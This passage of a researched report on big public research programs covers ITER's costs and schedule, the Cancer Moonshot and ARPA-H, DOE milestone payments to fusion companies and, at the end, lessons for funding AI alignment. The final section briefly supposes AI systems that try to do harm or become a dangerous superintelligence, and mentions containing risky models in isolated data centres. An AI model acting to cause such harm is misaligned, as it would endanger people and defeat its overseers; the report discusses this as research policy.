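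An estimate based instead on the American figures came to $49.5 billion. The ITER Organization called this "highly inaccurate" because contracts cost more in the United States and the American estimate included a 50 percent allowance for surprises. The allowance raised the American figure but did not necessarily make it less accurate, since the reviewers warned that ITER's own estimate had no such allowance. Totals also vary depending on whether they cover costs only up to first operation or through to deuterium–tritium operation, and on how they treat inflation.

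The newest figures are also hard to reconcile. Barabaschi put the extra cost of the 2024 plan at €5 billion, of which Europe's 45.6 percent share would be €2.3 billion. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that European auditors expect the European Union alone to need another €4.2 billion, partly because of inflation. Either the two figures cover different costs or €5 billion is too low. Barabaschi declined to give a total in 2024. He has since written that ITER showed fusion facilities can cost nearly ten times what would be desirable for widespread use, and that the international partnership was a substantial cause of the overrun.

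### Progress to December 2026

Assembly restarted in September 2024 and has since gone much faster. Preparing and installing one module, a vessel sector with its thermal shield and two magnet coils, took 18 months in 2021 and as little as 6.5 months in 2025. The last vessel sector reached Cadarache in October 2026, 16 years after Europe began making its share. On November 25 and 26, engineers lowered the seventh of the nine modules between two already in place. It weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear, and the planned gap was 48 millimetres at its narrowest. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the work is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and that the last two modules are expected by the second quarter of 2027.

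The dates of 2034 and 2039 had not moved by December. Being ahead of schedule is only mildly encouraging, because the schedule was just two years old and its planners knew about the repairs and had good reason to leave slack. ITER may also have missed a more ambitious target. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* reported early in 2026 that ITER aimed to install all nine modules by the end of the year.

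The magnets have passed their first tests at working temperature. Between August and October ITER cooled one of the 18 large D-shaped coils to −269°C and ran 34,000 amperes through it, half the operating current. The coil bent as the models had predicted, according to a Russian news report, *«Искусственное солнце» всё ближе к запуску* (2026). ITER will test only a few coils this way, and the installed coils will first carry their full current inside the finished machine.

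The next big job is to weld all nine sectors together at the same time. Nobody has done this on such a scale, and it requires the regulator's permission. After that, workers have to fit 440 shield blocks, 54 divertor sections and 18 kilometres of cable inside a vessel whose exact shape they won't know until the welding is finished.

ITER's funding is also at risk. The US Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification* proposed cutting the American contribution from $200 million to $77.5 million while the government reassesses ITER's place in its fusion strategy. The United States has delivered its main magnets but still owes other equipment, including much of the cooling system.

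### Have smaller machines overtaken it?

Critics of ITER think smaller tokamaks with stronger magnets will reach its goals first. The physics is sound. A tokamak of a given size can carry a current roughly in proportion to its magnetic field. By the formula above, doubling both roughly doubles the confinement time. The stronger field also lets the plasma withstand more pressure, which can raise its fusion power as much as sixteenfold. ITER's designers could not do this because the superconductors that make such fields practical were not available in quantity when they chose their magnets. Making those magnets took about 17 years, during which ITER could not switch to better ones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a much smaller tokamak with the newer superconductors. In POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*, the company describes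 it as cheaper.

Barabaschi replies that a compact machine has to spread its heat over a smaller surface, and that heat on the wall is already one of the hardest problems in fusion. A power plant also needs a layer of lithium around the plasma to make tritium, with shielding behind it. Together these are typically about 1.3 metres thick, even in a smaller machine. In *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (Science|Business, 2024), he said he was "very sceptical" of companies' promises of commercial power by 2040. He has an interest in defending ITER, but his objections concern power plants, and a smaller machine might still produce a burning plasma before ITER does. ITER plans to reach a Q of 10 in 2044, so rivals have 18 years to produce one first.

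The claim that ITER trains suppliers has better evidence, because much of the training has already happened. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of niobium–tin wire, the superconductor in ITER's strongest magnets. Nine suppliers raised this to 100 tonnes a year and delivered almost 700 tonnes. Some of this experience will be of limited use to companies that build their magnets from a different superconductor, though, like ITER, they need vacuum vessels, microwave heaters and pellet injectors. But most of these benefits came from making the parts, so they are a weaker argument for finishing ITER than for having started it.

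Sibylle Günter, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, makes a better case for finishing ITER. She told Physics World in 2024 that she knew of no other project that would study the problems of fusion as comprehensively in the foreseeable future. ITER is eventually meant to run for up to 3,000 seconds at a Q of 5 and to test sections of wall that make tritium. Such a wall must make enough tritium, fit in ITER's dimensions and survive ITER's full range of conditions, and Barabaschi writes that no existing design does all three. A company that produced a burning plasma before ITER might still need those tests before it could build a power plant.

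## The Cancer Moonshot and ARPA-H since 2016

In January 2016 President Barack Obama put his vice president, Joe Biden, in charge of the new Cancer Moonshot, which was supposed to make a decade's worth of progress against cancer in five years. Nobody had defined a decade's worth of progress, so nobody could check whether the Moonshot was on time, whereas ITER's members can measure their delays against an agreed schedule. Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in 2022 with a measurable goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years. That year Congress also created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) to pay for riskier medical research than NIH usually funds.

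### What the first Moonshot paid for

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 authorised $1.8 billion for the Moonshot over seven years, and Congress eventually provided all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cancer Moonshot* (2023). This was a small surge compared with the 1971 campaign, when the NCI's budget rose by 63 percent in one year. The Moonshot's last instalment, $216 million in fiscal 2023, was about 3 percent of the NCI's budget.

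A "Blue Ribbon Panel" of outside experts chose the priorities. It surveyed current research, took suggestions from people involved in cancer research and care, and in September 2016 recommended ten areas that seemed ready to advance faster with more money. Several involved building tools that many scientists could use, such as a national system for sharing data. Others included immunotherapy (treatment that uses the immune system), drug resistance, childhood cancers, side effects and wider use of proven prevention. The panel was more cautious than the planners of the 1964 virus program, who had based it on a single assumption about what caused leukemia.

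The money supported 250 research projects and more than 70 programs and consortia, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Moonshot*. Scientists in the Human Tumor Atlas Network, for example, build public three-dimensional maps of tumours as they grow from precancerous tissue into advanced cancer. *The Cancer Moonshot Immuno-Oncology Translational Network at 5* reports that an immunotherapy network had catalogued 55 shared datasets after about five years.

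Another group studied childhood cancers in which two genes have joined, as they do in chronic myeloid leukemia. Imatinib treats that leukemia by blocking the protein the joined genes produce. In Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, the researchers found, so far only in the laboratory, that they could kill the cells by making them accumulate too much of the corresponding protein.

Some of the work has reached patients. In the ViPOR trial, NCI doctors gave a five-drug combination to people with lymphoma that had stopped responding to standard treatment. Rathmell (2024), in *Cancer Moonshot Update*, quotes one of the doctors, Christopher Melani, as saying that many of the patients would otherwise have died within a year, and that a good proportion were still alive after two. The trial had no comparison group, so his estimate of survival without the drugs rests on experience with similar patients.

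Kimryn Rathmell, then the NCI director, reported that by 2023 the Moonshot had produced more than 3,400 publications, 89 clinical trials and 78 patent filings. These numbers measure research activity rather than whether patients live longer. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2023 that the effect on health was still unknown, partly because research takes so long to reach patients.

Rathmell also cited two figures that have little to do with the Moonshot. One was the 124 immunotherapy approvals since 2017. New drugs usually take a decade or more to develop, so grants that began in 2017 can't explain many of those approvals. The other was Goddard and colleagues' estimate of how many deaths prevention and screening had averted since 1975, mostly through tobacco control. She was more careful about data sharing, acknowledging that Moonshot scientists might simply be following a trend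 across cancer research. An evaluator could measure the program's own effect by comparing its grant winners with applicants who narrowly lost, as Jacob and Lefgren did for ordinary NIH grants.

### When the money ended

The Moonshot's dedicated funding stopped after fiscal 2023. Congress raised the rest of the NCI's budget by $120 million the next year, which replaced a little over half of the missing $216 million. In *Fiscal Year 2024 Appropriation Brings Clarity and Difficult Choices*, Rathmell (2024) wrote that the institute would pay most continuing grants only 95 percent of what it had promised. Established scientists would generally need a score in the best 10 percent to win a new grant, a cutoff she called "disappointingly low".

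This hard landing was mild because the NCI spread part of the loss over existing grants and still had unspent Moonshot money from earlier years, about $118 million of which it later committed. NIH as a whole lost $678 million in Cures Act funding in 2024, and Congress replaced $300 million of that, according to the journalist Erin Schumaker (2024).

Biden had asked for another $2.9 billion for 2025 and 2026. By September 2023 no one in Congress had introduced a bill to renew the program.

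### Halving the death rate by 2047

If the age-adjusted death rate falls by a constant fraction *r* each year, the rate after 25 years is (1 − *r*)²⁵ of its starting value. Halving the rate in that time therefore requires an *r* of 0.027, or 2.7 percent a year. The table compares this with the actual rate of decline in three periods. The first two figures come from *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction*, a study by NCI researchers and their collaborators. The third is a rough calculation from the mortality figures given earlier, about 146 deaths per 100,000 in 2019 and 142 in 2023.

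| Period | Decline per year | Fall after 25 years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 2016–2019 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 2019–2023 | about 0.7% | about 16% |
| Needed for the goal | 2.7% | 50% |

When Biden announced the goal, the latest trend, if continued, would have achieved most of it without any new program. But that trend covered only four years and depended heavily on lung cancer mortality, which was falling by 4.7 percent a year, largely because people had given up smoking. Breast cancer mortality was falling by only 1.2 percent a year. The decline appears to have slowed since 2019, though rounding makes the exact figure uncertain. The slowdown may be partly temporary, because the pandemic delayed diagnosis and treatment. Even so, the country will miss the goal by a wide margin unless the decline speeds up a great deal.

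Some of the necessary improvement would not require new discoveries. Many people skip recommended screening. Some states also had much higher death rates than others, as Norman Sharpless, the NCI director when Biden set the goal, pointed out in The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal*. The relaunched Moonshot therefore covered screening, prevention and access to care as well as research. Progress against pancreatic and liver cancer probably depends on better treatments, but new drugs are not always much better than old ones. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis of 161 drug approvals for solid tumours since 2017, which found a substantial benefit in only 35 percent.

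The administration placed many of the new research programs in ARPA-H, which promised $240 million for cancer in September 2023.

### How ARPA-H works

ARPA-H is modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that paid for the forerunner of the internet. Where NIH relies mostly on review panels, ARPA-H gives much of the responsibility to one program manager:

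1. The agency hires a scientist or engineer as a program manager for a limited term of three to six years.
2. The manager picks a health problem and answers a standard list of questions devised by George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s. They include what the program would do, how people handle the problem today and how anyone would know that the new approach was working.
3. If the agency approves the program, the manager sets numerical targets and chooses teams from universities and companies, known as performers.
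4. The teams receive money as they reach milestones. At each decision point the manager can continue a project or stop it.
5. If a project succeeds, a company, an investor or another agency is supposed to take it over.

ARPA-H's budget has been much steadier than presidents' plans for it. These figures come from the agency's fiscal 2027 budget request, *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*.

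| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2023 | $5.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | $945 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2027 | $945 million | Undecided when the agency made its request |

Joe Biden first sought more than six times as much money for the new agency, ARPA-H, as Congress gave it. Donald Trump has sought to cut its budget by 37 percent.

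### A program for cancer surgeons

One of ARPA-H's first cancer programs, Precision Surgical Interventions, set out to help surgeons tell during an operation whether any of the tumour is left. Surgeons usually remove a tumour with a margin of healthy tissue, and a pathologist then examines the edges under a microscope. The full results can take days, and if there is cancer at the edge, the patient may need a second operation. Cutting more widely the first time would lower this risk but could damage nerves or blood vessels.

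ARPA-H asked for devices that would find leftover cancer during surgery, and for others that would make nerves and blood vessels easier to see. In August 2024 it offered up to $150 million to the program's first eight teams. The problem is unusually well suited to milestones because a team can measure how small a deposit of cancer its device detects and how long a scan takes. A clinical trial could then show whether fewer patients need second operations. ARPA-H has not yet claimed such a result, and the accomplishments section of its 2027 budget request does not list this program.

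The accomplishments it does list are mostly early steps. One team wants to print a working human heart in under an hour and has printed a full-sized heart structure in four hours. Another used machine learning to generate 66.7 million scores for how well some 3,000 existing drugs might treat 22,000 diseases. ARPA-H credits this project with helping to save a man with a rare blood disorder after other treatments had failed. One recovery is encouraging, but doctors will have to test many more of the predictions to find out how often they are right.

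### Does DARPA's method suit biology?

Supporters of ARPA-H think review panels avoid risk. A proposal that half of a panel loves and the other half thinks is impossible will often lose to one that everybody considers solid. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* notes some evidence that such reviews are less likely to fund high-risk projects with large potential benefits. A program manager doesn't need a consensus among rival scientists and can back several incompatible approaches at once. DARPA has also had success in biology. In 2013 it offered the biotechnology company Moderna up to $25 million for research on messenger RNA, the technology behind the company's later Covid vaccine.

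Critics reply that the armed forces can tell DARPA what they need and buy the result, while a new medical device has to satisfy regulators, doctors, insurers and investors. Federal energy research had the same difficulty in the 1970s. Moderna's vaccine only partly answers this objection, since the government was a very large customer during the pandemic. ARPA-H tried to address the problem by setting up an Investor Catalyst Hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to help its teams bring products to market.

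Critics also argue that engineering is more predictable than drug development. Engineers can calculate fairly well whether an aircraft with a given weight and thrust will fly. A drug can pass every test in animals and still fail in people, and most drugs that enter human trials do fail. Milestones can also end good work too early. A strict manager might have dropped Taxol after its weak early results in mice. Developing a drug can also take longer than a program manager's term. Imatinib took 11 years to get from the decisive mouse experiment to approval, nearly twice the longest term a manager can serve.

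These objections are much stronger for some programs than for others. Doctors already understand the biology behind the surgical devices well enough, but not the biology behind ARPA-H's work on Alzheimer's disease and ageing. A team working on those problems could reach all its targets and learn only that they were the wrong ones. Still, ARPA-H gets about 3 percent as much money as NIH, so its supporters don't have to show that its method is better in general, only that it finds a few valuable projects NIH would have missed. Most of its programs are too new to tell whether it has.

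### The agency under Trump

ARPA-H promotes itself mainly on speed, calling itself a "time machine for health". Its own figures for fiscal 2025 show that it committed only 6.9 percent of its money in the first year, against a target of 60 percent, and had 27 program managers instead of the planned 50. The money did not expire after a year, and the change of administration may have caused some of the delay, but the staffing problem was older. GAO's *Strategic Workforce Planning Needed to Address Recruitment and Hiring Challenges at ARPA-H* (2024) found that the agency had no process for planning whom to recruit, a serious gap because program managers serve limited terms. GAO did not assess the agency's science.

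In August 2025 the government cancelled several ARPA-H programs, including ones on hospital cybersecurity and artificial intelligence for medical imaging. BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head* cites a Politico report, based on eight anonymous sources, that put the cancelled funding at about $150 million. The ability to stop projects is supposed to be a strength of the DARPA model, but the reason for stopping them matters. General Groves dropped the centrifuge because its parts kept failing, whereas a health department spokesperson said ARPA-H was keeping its work in line with "Administration priorities" and with its role among research funders. The agency still launched a cybersecurity program for medical devices that November.

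In February 2026 Trump signed the law that gave ARPA-H $1.5 billion for the year. *ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations* (Chun, 2026) reports that the agency laid off at least 15 of its about 130 staff the same week. A few days earlier it had told the nonprofit that ran its Cambridge hub that it intended to end most or all of their agreement. When members of Congress protested, an ARPA-H official denied that the hub would close and said the agency was evaluating vendors (*Feds Winding Down ARPA-H Research Hub in Cambridge*, Banker & Tradesman, 2026).

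The administration has asked for $945 million again for fiscal 2027. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee rejected the administration's much larger proposed cut to NIH. But the two chambers still had to negotiate a final budget.

ARPA-H's priorities have moved away from cancer towards chronic disease, ageing, domestic drug manufacturing and competition with China. Its new director, Alicia Jackson, hopes that other technologies, such as laboratory-made antibodies, will one day make vaccines obsolete. Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected that antibodies cost far more than vaccines and that people need repeated doses because the immune system does not learn to make its own (Fierce Biotech, *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech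 race' against China*).

ARPA-H continues to do some cancer work. It is building a data network for childhood cancer and plans a program on radiotherapy that would work against all cancers. In October 2026 it launched SURPASS, a program to speed up clinical trials of new treatments (The Cancer Letter, *ARPA-H launches SURPASS program to accelerate clinical trials*, 2026). Faster trials would be useful even if nobody can yet predict which cancer treatments will work.

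## Milestone payments to private fusion companies since 2020

In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress authorised the Department of Energy to fund fusion in a new way, through milestone payments to private companies. Investors were then starting to put billions of dollars into these companies. The companies pay more than half of the cost and propose their own targets, whereas ARPA-H's managers set the targets for their teams. The model was a NASA program that had paid companies to develop cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station.

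### NASA's cargo program

In 2006 NASA was preparing to retire the Space Shuttle and wanted private companies to take over some of the Shuttle's deliveries. It offered SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million, divided among milestones such as design reviews, engine tests, rounds of private fundraising and demonstration flights. Rocketplane Kistler met its first few milestones and collected $32 million, but then failed to raise the private money that another milestone required. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 and soon offered $170 million to a replacement, Orbital Sciences.

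SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012, nearly three years later than first planned, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million. These totals include $118 million each for milestones that NASA added later to reduce the risk of failure, which raised the program's cost even though the payment for each milestone was fixed. Each company spent more of its own money than NASA paid it.

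The milestones were easy to write because the physics of rockets was settled. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. If the exhaust leaves at 3.1 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must start about 21 times as heavy as it finishes, which is barely practical. With two stages that each supply half the speed, each needs a ratio of only about 4.5. Engineers who have measured an engine's thrust and a tank's weight can therefore calculate whether the finished rocket will reach orbit, so an engine test is useful evidence about the final goal, even though rockets that pass such tests sometimes explode.

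Fusion engineers have no equally reliable formula for a plasma, which is why ITER's expected gain is so uncertain.

In December 2008, NASA also ordered twelve cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, before either company's new rocket had flown. The Energy Department has placed no such orders for fusion power.

In its post *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has the largest tokamak under construction in America, puts the cost of NASA's program at $788 million and compares it with a US space market of $143 billion a year. The comparison is much too generous because that market includes satellite television and government programs that existed long before SpaceX.

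### From authorisation to payment

The Energy Department announced its fusion program in September 2022. Applicants had to propose a series of milestones leading towards the design of a pilot plant, a first small power station. In May 2023 the department chose eight companies with very different machines:

- **Tokamaks:** Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Tokamak Energy.
- **Stellarators:** Thea Energy and Type One Energy.
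- **Lasers:** Focused Energy and Xcimer Energy.
- **Magnetic mirror:** Realta Fusion.
- **Pinch:** Zap Energy.

The companies were to share $46 million over the first 18 months, in amounts from $3 million to $15 million. But they did not finish negotiating their agreements until June 2024, largely because they objected to the government's usual claim on inventions. Under the compromise they reached, the government gains rights to an invention only when it pays for the milestone that produced it.

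When a company thinks it has met a milestone, it sends the department a report. A panel of experts compares the report with criteria that both sides set in advance. If the panel approves, the department pays the agreed sum. If the work costs more than expected, the company covers the difference.

Congress authorised $415 million for the milestone program through fiscal 2027, but GAO found that Congress had appropriated only about $86 million, roughly a fifth, by fiscal 2024. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* lists $71.2 million for all the department's fusion partnerships with companies in fiscal 2025. Even if the milestone program had received all of it, the total would have been less than 40 percent of the amount authorised.

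In June 2025 the Department of Energy invited more companies to apply, because the original eight no longer represented the range of private fusion designs. It offered $10 million to newcomers and $15 million for additional work linked to a participating company. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reports that newcomers would have to accept standard terms on inventions, which avoided another year of bargaining.

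### What counts as a milestone

The table lists milestones that companies had passed by late 2026. The first five come from the Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025), and the rest from company statements and news reports.

| Company | Milestone | Payment, where disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Focused Energy | Simulated a laser target with high gain | – |
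| Focused Energy | Focused an ion beam for igniting the fuel | – |
| Realta Fusion | Modelled a mirror machine with a gain of at least 5 | – |
| Thea Energy | Narrowed its choice to one family of stellarator designs | – |
| Thea Energy | Built and ran one superconducting magnet coil | – |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Applied for a radioactive materials licence, and worked with local communities and on training | $1.7 million |
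| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Tested a full-size production magnet | $8 million |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Produced an early power plant design and a technology roadmap | – |
| Xcimer Energy | Produced an early power plant design and a technology roadmap | – |

The magnet test is the closest to a rocket engine test. The magnet, one of 18 that will surround the plasma in the company's SPARC tokamak, ran for a month under the conditions it will face there. Engineers can measure its field and current directly, and they know how the field affects the plasma well enough for the result to be informative.

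Realta's milestone is much weaker evidence. Mirror designs of the 1970s had a gain barely above 1, so a credible design with a gain of 5 would be a big improvement. But experts can confirm that a company ran a simulation competently without knowing whether a real plasma will behave as simulated. At the National Ignition Facility, simulations by some of the world's best-equipped laser scientists predicted ignition ten years too early.

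All eight companies were due to present plant designs and roadmaps around the end of 2025. The department approved Xcimer's in June 2026 and then agreed to pay the company up to $30.5 million for further milestones, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). That is at least twice what any company could earn in the first phase. Commonwealth Fusion Systems also passed a review by a panel of 14 experts in 2026.

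Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the milestones are. Each of the first five had a numerical target, but the department treats most of those numbers as the companies' confidential information. In its 2025 announcement, the department said the five companies not yet on the list were still working on their early milestones, but it did not disclose whether any was late. NASA, by contrast, dismissed Rocketplane Kistler publicly, which showed that it would enforce its terms.

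### Did $46 million unlock $350 million?

By January 2025 the eight companies had raised over $350 million from private investors since their selection, more than seven times the government's $46 million. The department called this an amplification of public money. In *DOE's Fusion Bet Is Working*, a post on a commercial grants website, Griffin (2026) went further, claiming that the federal money had "unlocked" the private money.

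The timing of the private investment alone cannot show that the milestone programme caused it. The Department of Energy counted investment from May 2023, more than a year before it signed the agreements, so the companies could have raised much of the money before they could earn any payments. They also had to raise private money to qualify for the payments, and the department had favoured companies that looked able to do so. Its later budget request attributed $386 million of new investment to only four of the eight companies.

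Investors also funded fusion without this program. They put more than $3 billion into fusion companies in fiscal 2022, before the department had selected any companies. In 2024 Pacific Fusion, which was not among the eight, raised $900 million, more than twice what the eight combined had raised by the following January. Its investors agreed to release the money in stages as the company met milestones of its own.

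The program may still have helped. Officials told GAO that the department's vetting gave investors more confidence in the chosen companies, which is plausible for small firms whose physics few investors can assess. In 2017, the economist Sabrina Howell tested for a similar effect by comparing companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed much smaller Energy Department grants of about $150,000. Winning a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 percent. But she found that the grants probably worked by paying for prototypes rather than by certifying a company's quality. Milestone money arrives after the work is finished, so it is less useful for building a first prototype.

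### What payment on results rewards

Suppose the government offers $4 million toward an experiment. With a grant, the company receives the money whether or not the experiment works. With a milestone payment, it receives the money only if the experiment works, so a company that is 90 percent likely to succeed would receive $3.6 million on average, three times the $1.2 million for a company that is 30 percent likely to succeed. Companies therefore have a reason to propose milestones they are almost sure to meet, and the department can prevent this only if it knows how hard each milestone is.

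The delay also makes the payment worth less. If investors expect a return of 20 percent a year, $4 million in two years is worth $2.8 million today. A company with plenty of cash can wait, but the delay can exclude one that has a good idea and no backers.

The richest companies may not need the program. Two industry representatives told GAO that their companies had not applied because of the government's claim on inventions. One also saw no financial gain in winning, and the other thought the awards were small compared with the capital the company had already raised. For Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the maximum of $15 million is 1.5 percent of the $1 billion investment it announced in 2026. The company would almost certainly have built and tested its magnet anyway, because SPARC cannot run without it. The $8 million may have paid more for independent verification than for new research.

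Milestone payments do protect taxpayers, however. The government paid for all of Livermore's unused mirror machine, but if Realta's mirror fails, the government will lose only what it has paid for earlier milestones. It can also support several rival designs without promising to build any of them.

### Who pays for the shared problems

Every company that burns deuterium and tritium will need materials that withstand fast neutrons and a way to make its own tritium. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. It would have to replace this tritium in a breeding blanket, a layer around the plasma containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or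 hit other materials, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by one. A blanket that replaced only 90 percent of the tritium would leave the plant more than 5 kilograms short each year.

GAO reported in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated such a blanket on a large scale. A company has little reason to pay for all the necessary research if its competitors can use the results, and investors usually want a product sooner. Conner Prochaska, director of ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, argues that venture capitalists do not pay to solve "the fundamental science challenges" behind a company's milestones.

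Most of the money for these problems is therefore still public and does not depend on results. In fiscal 2025 the department had $154 million for fusion materials and the fuel cycle, more than twice its budget for partnerships with companies. Part of this money supports teams of laboratories and universities working on problems common to many designs. *Fusion fired up?* (Nuclear News, 2025) lists the first six teams, including groups testing blankets, tritium processing and irradiated materials. ARPA-E separately supports 13 projects on the wall that faces the plasma, and in April 2026 it promised $135 million over 18 months for fusion technology in general.

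GAO mainly criticized the department for having no finished plan to connect this work. The department's 2024 strategy listed risks such as shortages of parts and trained workers, but gave no timetable for dealing with them. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibilities, respond to the risks and set measurable targets. The department agreed and promised a roadmap by mid-2025.

It published a first version that October and the final one on June 9, 2026, aiming to put fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s. Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six technical challenges. Four concern materials, blankets and tritium, so the planners recognised the shared problems. The roadmap sets technical targets for the next two to ten years, but the American Nuclear Society's *DOE’s latest fusion strategy aims for commercial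 energy by the 2030s* (2026) notes that it commits the department to no particular level of funding. The fusion act of 1980 had the same weakness. When the final roadmap appeared, the administration was asking Congress to cut the fusion research budget for fiscal 2027 by $40 million to $50 million, depending on the account.

Britain relies more on public ownership. A government-owned company is designing a prototype power plant called STEP for the site of a former coal-fired station in Nottinghamshire, with a target date of 2040. In 2025 the government promised £2.5 billion for fusion over five years. Because STEP has to work as a whole plant, its designers have to deal with tritium and materials themselves. But taxpayers will bear most of the cost if the project fails, and the government has committed early to one design, a compact form of tokamak.

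Britain's Atomic Energy Authority is also setting up a public facility for testing ways to breed tritium. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says in *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* that it will be the first user. So one of the best-funded companies in the American program will depend on a foreign government's laboratory to test tritium breeding, one of the main unknowns in its power plant.

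### Private fusion in 2026

Private companies are now building some of the largest new fusion experiments in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 53 companies reported raising $2.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times the federal fusion research budget. They had raised almost $9 billion since 2021.

Several companies have set target dates between 2027 and the mid-2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose SPARC machine was almost 80 percent complete in 2026, aims to pass Q = 1 in 2027 and to open a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion Energy has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity in 2028. Pacific Fusion plans a demonstration plant by 2030 that would release more energy than the whole facility uses. Xcimer started a prototype laser in June 2026 and hopes to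 supply the grid in the mid-2030s.

These companies have better magnets, lasers and computers than the planners of 1976 had, and some already have customers. But the physicist Richard Post predicted in 1971 that fusion would be economical by 1990, and the companies' dates may also prove too early. As of October 2025, only the National Ignition Facility had reported ignition. SPARC will be the first major test of whether private funding has produced the plasma performance that investors expect. Even if it succeeds, SPARC will not generate electricity, and its builders will still have to show that they can breed tritium.

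## Lessons for public funding of AI alignment

Governments have so far spent little on AI alignment, and several people have called for a crash program. Alignment researchers can state their goal and run experiments on today's AI models. But they have no agreed theory of how to make a far more capable system safe, and in that respect the field is closer to cancer research in 1971 than to rocketry in 1961.

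### What alignment researchers agree on

The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international research fund, and has published short statements by the fund's expert advisers. All of them think alignment is important, and the institute expects that today's methods won't be enough for future systems. But Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that although the goals are simple to state, researchers still have much to do to make them concrete. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, hopes the work will both reduce the risks and clarify how severe they are.

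Researchers also disagree about where to look for a solution, much as Kuhn's early electricians did. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Two of the advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, want mathematical guarantees. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded the non-profit LawZero to build AI that has no goals of its own. Many others test existing models for bad behaviour and train it out of them. Resolution, a new non-profit, dismisses some of that work as "empirical metric climbing" in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* and argues that theory offers more ways to check whether a result is true.

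The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers have to rely on substitutes for this experiment, such as honesty tests, measurements inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Researchers must judge how much these reveal about a more capable system. Developers who want to make AI more capable have an easier job, because they can train a model, measure its performance and try again.

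AI alignment is mature enough for researchers to measure and reduce many known faults in current models, but not to work out from theory what would keep a much more capable model safe.

### Proposals for a crash program

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), an early proposal published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond called on the US government to make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The companies would train the riskiest models in secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks. The project would also let academic researchers study the insides of large models and provide a platform for training the government's own. Hammond put the cost at several billion dollars. He compared this with at most about $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and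 $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project.

Hammond called the understanding of how AI systems could go wrong "immature at best". He saw this as a reason to build more powerful models early, under tight security, so that researchers could find the dangers before companies sold such models. The best argument for the National Ignition Facility was similar, since scientists needed the machine to discover where their predictions failed. But a fusion capsule that behaves unexpectedly does little harm, whereas Hammond acknowledged that his project might produce a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

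Later proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI had different aims. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reports that in November 2024 a US congressional commission called for one to build AI at least as smart as people. Around the time Donald Trump returned to office, the entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt replied in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe* that such a program should include alignment. He wanted a massive increase in funding for many neglected and unconventional approaches at once. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes a single institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers, which would also draw top scientists away from risky work at AI companies.

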